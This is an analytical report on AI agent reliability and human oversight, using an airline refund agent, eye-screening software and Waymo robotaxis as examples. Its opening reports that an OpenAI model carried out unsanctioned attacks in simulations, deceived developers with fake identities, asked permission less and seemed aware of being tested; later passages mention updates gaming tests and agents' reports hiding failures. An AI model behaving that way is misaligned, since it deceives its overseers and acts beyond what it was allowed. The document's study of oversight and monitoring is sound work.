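GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September, shows how much can remain unresolved after a release. On the day the news about its successor broke, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that, among other things, the model created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers, though it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem, because the institute had also contributed to the system card and OpenAI may have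 known about some of this behaviour.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to make it. Companies have strong financial incentives to have the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. A company can also waive a veto it imposes on itself. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Rabanser and colleagues compare release thresholds to certification in aviation, where a system must meet set requirements before it enters service.

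OpenAI does not treat its tests as sufficient either. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections once the public has access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception" and a separate section on safeguards.

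### Evidence that expires

Reliability engineers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Rong Pan, Yili Hong and Min Xie argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition has to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results, so issuing a correct refund without an identity check is a failure. Passing the case to a clerk counts as a success if the agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide.

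The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and the analysis of incidents afterwards. It remains valid only while the operating conditions stay materially unchanged. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend putting all this into a written argument called a reliability case before giving a system more autonomy. A short one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Heading | Refund agent |
|---|---|
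| Intended function | Decide refund requests under the fare policy and issue the refunds |
| Operating conditions | The November fare policy, the current booking system, chats in English, refunds up to $500 |
| Failure | A wrong refund or denial, or a correct refund without an identity check or the traveller's confirmation |
| Metrics | Failures per 1,000 requests, grouped by severity |
| Tests | Simulated travellers, including reworded requests, tool faults and attempted fraud |
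| Monitoring | Alerts on unusual refunds, and a weekly sample that staff grade |
| Limits and expiry | No evidence on group bookings; retest after any change to the model, policy or tools |

Their worked example uses self-driving cars. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox recorded 479 disengagements on California roads, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles, because its cars had driven so far. Zoox had only 58 but the highest rate, 0.593. Ranking the four companies by number of disengagements would almost reverse their ranking by rate.

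The same records show whether a system is improving. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2%, which was too small to distinguish from no change, so Pan, Hong and Xie recommend further monitoring rather than claiming progress. They also warn that disengagement records leave out dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

For AI agents, the equivalent of miles could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. But Pan, Hong and Xie know of no field repository that records agents' failures together with how much the agents were used. So their programme specifies what evidence a company should collect, but can't yet show how often deployed agents fail. They also concede that nobody has measured how much their recommended controls improve agents' reliability in the field.

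Once an agent is in use, engineers treat every change to it as a possible repair. If the airline rewrites the agent's instructions after a run of wrong refunds, it should record the new version, retest the affected parts and compare the failure rate before and after. Pan, Hong and Xie would apply the same procedure to an agent that updates itself, with a person confirming any important change. Without these checks, an update might raise the agent's test score by exploiting a flaw in the test, or make the agent worse at something it used to do well.

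This argument supports monitoring and ongoing assessment much more strongly than it supports per-action approval. Even a perfect test in March can't detect a change in how travellers use the agent in June, so somebody has to keep checking whether the operating conditions still hold. Pan, Hong and Xie want early use limited to tasks that a person confirms, and they want irreversible actions to stay gated until the controls have worked in the field. That would allow the airline to remove the clerk from routine refunds once it has the records to justify doing so.

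OpenAI has proposed something similar for model training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 Astra news broke, would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects AI developers to struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

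### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability is a temporary problem because models will become so capable that they rarely fail, making separate reliability tests a waste of effort.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can state complete confidence every time and be right. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and so can't treat one group worse than another. But current models are far from perfect, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, accuracy alone can't distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one.

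The paper concedes too much about the perfect agent. Such an agent could solve every task and still skip the identity check, as the paper's example of a harmless violation shows. Perfect accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy in live use, where requests differ from those in the test.

However, their reply may become less convincing about consistency as models improve. No model in their study scored much above 82% on τ-bench. If a later agent succeeded on 99.9% of attempts, its outcome consistency would be at least 0.996 however its errors were distributed, so the airline would learn little from measuring consistency. The severity of the errors would still matter. At 2,000 refunds a day, the agent would get about two wrong each day, and the airline would need to know whether a typical error costs $20 or wipes its booking records.

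GPT-6.1 Astra is direct evidence that capability doesn't bring reliability by itself. Zeff reports that it was better than OpenAI's previous models at completing difficult tasks without human help, but more deceptive and worse at asking permission than its predecessor. This is only one model, but Princeton's results are also mixed, with calibration and safety improving more than consistency and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, even these gains came from targeted work and not from capability alone.

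### Is the advice too vague to follow?

An airline can't tell from the advice "complement, not replace" how good the scores must be or how many clerks to keep. A company could say it had followed this advice after running a few tests and asking one employee to glance at the logs.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and predictability for customer service agents, and stricter safety requirements for destructive operations by agents that write code. They also suggest raising the requirements as agents become more autonomous. Moderate reliability may be enough if a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, which they think explains why coding assistants became so popular despite their errors.

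The airline could turn this into a series of release gates. While a clerk approves every refund, the agent needs only modest scores. To issue refunds under $100 on its own, it needs high consistency and enough discrimination to send doubtful requests to staff. To issue refunds up to $500, it also needs three months of live use with few errors. The payment cap and the alarms stay in place at every stage. The required safeguards can also increase with a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in its cybersecurity assessment, so it needed stronger safeguards before release.

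Reliability evaluation still lacks numerical thresholds for agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but they don't propose a figure for agents. Anyone setting a threshold would also have to specify how to run the test, including the number of runs per task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0.64, but it would score 0.76 on average with three runs per task and about 0.65 with fifty. If the required score were 0.7, the same agent would usually pass with three runs per task and fail with fifty.

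Setting lower requirements for supervised agents also assumes that the supervision works. Rabanser and colleagues call the human reviewer a "reliability backstop". But if a clerk has to approve 400 refunds a day and has stopped reading them, the agent is in effect acting alone, and the airline accepted its reliability scores only because a clerk was supposed to check its work.

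## The case that tested automation can take over from human review

Supporters of automation argue that once the clerk has stopped reading, the airline is paying for a check that catches very little, and that a well-tested program could do better.

Even a conscientious clerk would struggle to review 2,000 refund requests a day. At two minutes each, they take about 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Coding agents are harder to follow because they work fast and in parallel. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about companies that use Claude Code, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions open at once. Zhou started one agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three proposed code changes. If each action had needed approval, somebody would have had to stay up all night,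 or the agent would have sat idle. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), companies will soon deploy thousands of agents, and security experts don't always recommend keeping a person in the loop.

An automated check's accuracy is also easier to measure than a person's. The airline can run a classifier on 1,000 recorded actions, count the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks, and repeat the test after every update. A clerk's miss rate probably rises towards the end of a shift, unlike the classifier's, and the airline can't know by how much unless it has measured it.

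The most persuasive argument is that human review should have to pass the same test. The airline could plant 100 improper refunds in the clerk's queue over a few weeks. If she catches 30 and the classifier catches 80 of the same 100, with about as many false alarms, the airline would find it hard to justify keeping her approval as the main safeguard. Anthropic reports that its own classifier stopped more dangerous actions than developers did when approving actions by hand.

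One drawback of a steady error rate is that a classifier may misjudge the same kind of refund at any hour and for every traveller who requests it, whereas ten clerks will rarely all misread the same request. A fraudster who finds the error can exploit it until somebody fixes it.

### How far supporters take the argument

The engineers in Vorwerck's article use the classifier for routine work and have people review the actions that worry them most. Zhou reviews each comment that Claude Code drafts on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, doesn't let the classifier approve emails or chat messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure.

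These companies have automated most per-action approvals but kept containment and monitoring. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, so the classifier can't approve them. Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a gateway that restricts what they can do. Magnussen thinks it would be very dangerous to let employees build their own agent workflows without telemetry, meaning automatic records of what the agents do.

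Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about how often the classifier errs. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. This shows that the classifier intervenes, but not how many blocks were right or how many harmful actions got through.

### Selective automation

An airline doesn't have to choose between reviewing every refund and reviewing none. In selective automation, the agent acts alone on the cases it is likely to get right, and people handle the rest. The procedure has four steps:

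1. The agent proposes a decision on each request and states how confident it is.
2. The airline picks a confidence cut-off, using past requests for which it knows the right answers.
3. Decisions above the cut-off take effect at once, and clerks review those below it.
4. Staff grade a random sample of the unreviewed decisions to find out whether the cut-off still works.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 of them wrong. The airline sends clerks the 200 decisions the agent is least confident about. If the agent's confidence is a good guide to its errors, 70 of the 100 failures might fall among those 200. The other 30 would be among the 800 decisions that nobody reviews, an error rate of 3.75%. If the agent's confidence is no better than chance, the 200 reviewed decisions contain only 20 failures, as any random 200 would. The remaining 80 failures go through, and the error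 rate among the 800 stays at 10%, even though the clerks do the same amount of work.

Clerks also miss some of the failures in front of them, which adds to the total:

| Failures that take effect, out of 1,000 requests | Confidence is a good guide | Confidence is no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks catch every failure they review | 30 | 80 |
| Clerks miss 20% | 44 | 84 |
| Clerks miss 50% | 65 | 90 |

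Selective automation can beat full review if people read more carefully when they have less to read. Suppose clerks who review all 1,000 decisions miss 60% of the failures, so 60 take effect. If they review only 200 and miss 20% of the failures among them, the total falls to 44, for a fifth of the work. They may well read more carefully, since about one in three of the decisions they see is now wrong, instead of one in ten. But if the agent's confidence is no better than chance at identifying failures, 84 take effect, and the airline would do better with full review.

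So the case depends heavily on discrimination, the metric for whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. In the good case, the clerks receive 70% of the failures but only about 14% of the successes (130 of 900). If the agent's ratings only divided requests into reviewed and unreviewed, its discrimination score would be about 0.78. By the same calculation, an agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash's GAIA score of 0.57 would send the clerks only about 33 of the 100 failures, and about 8.4% of the unreviewed decisions would be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so an airline has somewhat more reason for hope than a company with open-ended tasks. The airline would still need to measure its own agent, since Gemini 3.5 Flash does hardly better than chance even on τ-bench.

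The airline can also select cases for human review by what is at stake. Before Anthropic released its classifier, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and referred any sensitive ones to a person. Such a rule can catch a large mistake that the agent is confident about, which a confidence cut-off would let through.

### A precedent in eye screening

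Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised software called IDx-DR to detect it without a clinician reading the images. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the software then recommends either referral to an eye care professional or another screening in 12 months.

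The authorisation rested partly on a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Before the trial, the developers locked the software and discussed the pass marks with the FDA. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed the participants' eyes. Professional photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them without knowing the software's results.

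The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease, against a pass mark of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a pass mark of 82.5%. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected an average of 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations on schedule, and for many the alternative to the software is no examination.

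This is a form of selective automation. The software referred 238 of the 819 patients with complete results to specialists and cleared the other 581. Of those cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. The software caught all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It missed four of the 51 patients whose sight was at risk according to a fuller standard that included retinal scans.

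Abràmoff and colleagues go further than Anthropic in arguing for automation. They write that responsible and safe use in primary care requires removing expert review, because the clinic needs an answer while the patient is still there and a family doctor may not feel able to assess a retina. Some of them worked for IDx, the manufacturer, but the reading centre's independent grades make their figures easier to trust than those from a company's internal test.

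Two of the trial's results also count against removing the specialist too readily. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test, ten points more than in the clinics. The trial's stricter reference images and less experienced photographers probably explain much of the drop. The software also failed to flag six patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma, but stress that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. The software was not designed to detect glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the signs.

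The FDA removed only the clinician's reading of the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, limits the software to prescription use, one camera model and adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. A doctor must refer every patient with a positive result, and clinics must retest or refer anyone who gets no result. The manufacturer needs a new submission to the FDA before selling a version with changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The federal rule for this type of software, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, also requires operator training, testing under the expected conditions of use and a warning that patients need follow-up care.

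Adverse events can still be reported after release, and FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for these devices lists one report, from 2025, which involved glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. A single report is reassuring but weak evidence, because a patient whose disease the software misses may not find out for years and may never connect the disease to the software's error.

A trial of one system also doesn't cover its competitors. AEYE Health, which makes another autonomous screening system, ran its own studies with more than 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

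### A precedent on the road

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody driving, either in the car or remotely (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven this way up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

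Independent researchers reached a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, compares crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo (2026) now reports 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 220 million miles. Fatal crashes are so rare that even these distances provide less evidence about them.

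The overall figure averages over large differences between cities. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A company that looked only at the average might expect too much from a launch in a new city, just as an airline might expect too much from its refund agent when extending it to group bookings.

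Waymo removed the driver but kept several other precautions. Its cars operate in limited areas, and Quartz (2026) reports that they travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Remote staff can send guidance when the software can't determine how to proceed, but the software still does the driving. Companies must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which set up the reporting system mainly to track defects and enforce recalls.

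IIHS, whose study most clearly supports removing the driver, doesn't think this monitoring is good enough for a large expansion and is asking for improvements. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, so it can compare the mix of crash types but not crash rates.

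These crash comparisons also could not have justified removing the driver, because the data came from cars that were already driverless. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added other cities over the following years. Its record supports a gradual release in which the company counts failures and compares them with a human baseline, while the eye-screening trial shows that a test before release can justify automation.

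Driving also offers evidence against the common compromise of having a person supervise while software does the work. According to IIHS, drivers who supervise partial automation get tired of watching, and many trust the system too much. An airline that keeps a clerk just to watch its AI agent could have the same problem.

### What companies do now

Many companies have already adopted a limited version of this position, but support for it may be falling. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey on whether companies let agents change live systems without human review once automated tests pass. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some such changes or were working to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval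 for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, all self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Renascence puts the July sample at 108 enterprises. The two groups were different people, so part of the drop could come from who chose to answer. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The survey didn't establish why the share fell.

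The 56% also combines two different groups. Of all 140 respondents, 27% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 20% were still building towards allowing them. Few companies therefore seem to have gone further than Anthropic's customers.

In the previous year, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment had seen an AI agent or feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that reached customers. A company with one minor fault in 200 releases counts the same as one with constant trouble, so this figure is not a failure rate. It does show that internal tests often miss problems that appear in live use. The survey has no data on whether human reviewers would have caught those problems.

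An earlier survey in the series, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that only 5% of 157 enterprises fully trusted automated evaluation. Yet two-thirds of the 157 allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. Some may reasonably accept an imperfect test when a mistake is easy to reverse, while others may be in a hurry.

### Do the precedents carry over to AI agents?

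The two precedents resemble some agents much more than others:

| | Eye screening | Driverless taxi | Refund agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs from one camera model | Traffic on mapped city roads | Chats about bookings | Almost any request, file or web page |
| Possible outputs | Two results, or a request for better pictures | Steering, speed and stopping | A few tool calls | Any command its tools accept |
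| How to recognise an error | Expert readers' grades | Crashes and injuries | The refund policy | Often a matter of judgement |
| Response when unsure | Refer the patient | Slow down, stop or ask for advice | Pass the case to a clerk | Varies; stopping halfway through a job can itself do damage |

The refund agent compares fairly well with IDx's eye test. It has a narrow job, a written standard for errors and a safe way to hand over difficult cases. The airline could release it gradually and compare its error rate with the clerks' at each stage. The main differences are that travellers may try to deceive the agent, while patients have no reason to deceive an eye test, and that the airline may replace the underlying model several times a year. IDx locked its software before the trial.

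The eye-screening precedent offers little support for replacing human review of a general-purpose agent, because testers of such an agent have no fixed mix of requests to sample and no agreed definition of failure. The driverless taxi is a better comparison, because a busy street also produces situations that no tester foresaw. Waymo's record is good evidence that automation can cope with an open environment. But a car can take few actions, and a single crash usually harms a handful of people, whereas an agent with the wrong permissions could delete the records of every customer a company has.

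Supporters can reply that the classifier has a much narrower task than the agent it supervises. A coding agent may write almost any program, but the classifier only has to allow or block each proposed action, much as the eye software only has to refer a patient or not. This is a good reason to expect automated approval to become dependable before fully autonomous agents do. But the classifier's inputs are still open-ended, and the same command can be harmless in a test folder and disastrous on a live server. To measure the classifier's miss rate, someone has to decide which actions were dangerous, and that depends on what the user wanted.

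Removing people also removes a source of information. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) observes that autonomous eye screening gains speed and access by removing the clinician, but loses continual feedback. Clerks who correct refunds produce a steady supply of graded cases as they work. Once they stop, the airline has to pay someone to grade a sample, or it won't know whether the error rate that justified removing them still holds.

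## The case for keeping human oversight and redesigning it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents need human judgement while they run, but that today's agents weaken the attention and skill this judgement requires. For example, clerks who stop deciding refunds lose practice at deciding them, and Mitchell and colleagues think this happens even to clerks who stay on as supervisors. They want companies to keep the supervisor's job but redesign it.

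They argue first that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, because the agent chooses its own steps. With ten tools, a job of twenty steps allows 10²⁰ different sequences, without counting the different inputs to each tool. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing long sequences costs much more than testing single answers, so most companies can't afford good coverage. Checking only the finished work comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file, and the agent's own report may conceal the failure.

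This is a good argument for checking agents while they run, but it doesn't show that a person has to do it. A payment cap also limits the damage from sequences of actions that nobody foresaw. People are most useful where the airline can't write a good rule, as when a traveller asks for an exception after a death in the family.

### The irony of automation

The second half of the argument builds on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over. As the automation improves, operators get less of the practice they need to take over when it fails.

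Part of the problem is that people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. At the airline, a clerk who issued refunds for ten years may notice at once that the agent has misread a fare class, but a clerk hired after the agent arrived may not, having only ever seen the agent's answers.

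Operators also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening now. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who gets an alert seven hours into a coding agent's run has had no such preparation. The refund clerk is better off, because a traveller's case can wait while she reads it.

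Attention fails even sooner. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A company that installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator can also hardly expect the operator to check those decisions as they happen. This problem is greater with a coding agent than with the refund agent, because a clerk can compare the refund agent's decisions with a written policy.

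Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers often train models on people's feedback, which can include approvals. If tired clerks approve any refund with a fluent explanation, training could reward fluent explanations instead of correct refunds and make the clerks' job even harder. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, not as something observed in a working agent.

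### Do people who work with AI lose skill?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors can use AI to spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the two groups of patients, or between seasons, could explain some of the drop.

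A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. A moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

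Evidence from other kinds of work suggests some loss of skill, depending on how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found slower skill growth among ordinary users who showed stronger signs of relying on AI, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

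Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore too strong as a general finding. Skill loss is still a serious possibility, and an airline should test for it among its own clerks, especially since the colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years, not a whole career.

### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures and recommend combining several, because no single one is enough. They also call for research into how well these measures work, and the existing evidence is uneven.

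**Deliberate pauses** make people think before they accept a suggestion. For example, the clerk could record her own decision before seeing the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested pauses with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw ordinary explanations followed it in 64% of their answers, compared with 48% for people who had to pause. The pauses raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI managed 49%, so the pauses undid only part of the harm from bad advice. People also found the system with pauses more complex.

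Results for reviewing an AI's plan are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained an error. The software asked some people about the plan's assumptions and asked others to imagine changing a step. The first group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the second, but neither differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

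Pauses take time and annoy people, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using them selectively. The airline could require the clerk to decide on refunds above $500 before seeing the agent's recommendation, and show it to her immediately for all other refunds.

**Better interfaces** are meant to restore the reviewer's understanding of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tests one that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, so the user doesn't have to read a long log. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. An airline that introduced such an interface without measuring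 its effect might get faster approvals and wrongly assume they were also more accurate.

Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If the refund agent can't reach the fare database and relies on last month's rules, the clerk should see a warning instead of an ordinary recommendation.

**Training** seems to work better for building skill than for changing habits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, even in experts. Bainbridge thought people would understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The airline could provide these exercises at little expense by testing its clerks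 with the invented travellers it already uses to test the agent. This would mainly require staff time and work to add new kinds of failure, since clerks can practise only on faults that someone has thought to include.

**Rotation and breaks** have the least direct support. The half-hour limit is a good reason not to leave one person watching a quiet screen all day, but it comes from experiments on passive watching, not on reading refund requests. Rotation also takes up supervisors' time, in addition to requiring extra staff. If each new supervisor needs 15 minutes to understand what an agent is doing and can watch well for only 30, they spend half of every turn catching up.

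Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which the airline could use to decide when a clerk needs a break or retraining. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a coding agent in which participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous piece of work had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a single reminder that the agent can fail doesn't last. Planted errors also make the clerk's job harder, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

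**Practice without the AI** has the strongest precedent. According to Gan and Gan, reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. This was only a correlation, but it supports regular practice over relying on past experience.

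If the airline's clerks decided 2% of its 2,000 daily refunds from scratch, at eight minutes each, the airline would pay for a little over five hours of extra work a day. The work would maintain the clerks' skill, and comparing their 40 independent decisions with the agent's would help measure the agent's error rate.

Without such a rule, a cost-conscious company may let practice lapse precisely because its automated check is good. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a mathematical model of a company that weighs the cost of practice against the cost of errors:

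| | Weaker automated check | Stronger automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the check works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the check first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The company with the stronger check gets less day-to-day value from human skill, so it stops paying for practice. In the model, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors whenever the check fails would raise its costs by about 15%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any airline that plans to rely on its clerks when its classifier breaks down. Retraining them after the breakdown would be too late for the refunds already in the queue.

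### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stronger position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths in a program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits people have set.

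Their main reason is that risks to people grow as people give up control. An error at one step can spread through later steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak more data or do more damage. At the first four levels, developers decide which code the agent can use and can block dangerous functions. An agent that writes new code without limits could get around those blocks. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

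The missile example supports the need for independent evidence more strongly than the need for human approval on its own. The people involved could check other warning systems, but a clerk who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with.

The paper's broader analysis is also less decisive than its title. It sorts claims from research, product marketing and news reports by the values they affect, but does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy, but also says that benefits such as efficiency may increase with autonomy. The definition of full autonomy is hard to apply because one table puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents, while the text also requires that the code go beyond set limits.

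That condition makes the proposal easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the airline needs its clerk. A refund agent with a fixed set of tools is at most a level-four agent, and the airline still controls what the agent can do even if nobody approves individual refunds.

### Objections and replies

In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects on thinking are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often within a long plan. This is a good reply, but their appeal to users' own reports and to a study of brain activity during essay writing is weaker, because neither measures how well people supervise agents.

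Dissanayake and colleagues provide better evidence, though it is mixed. The 36 participants' experience with AI agents made no difference to how many hidden defects they resolved, but their programming skill did. Beginners resolved 17% and advanced programmers 57%. This suggests that people don't become good supervisors just by using agents. However, the group's overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Familiarity with the tasks may explain part of the gain, but people may well adapt if they learn about their mistakes. In ordinary work, they may never learn about mistakes such as approving a wrong refund.

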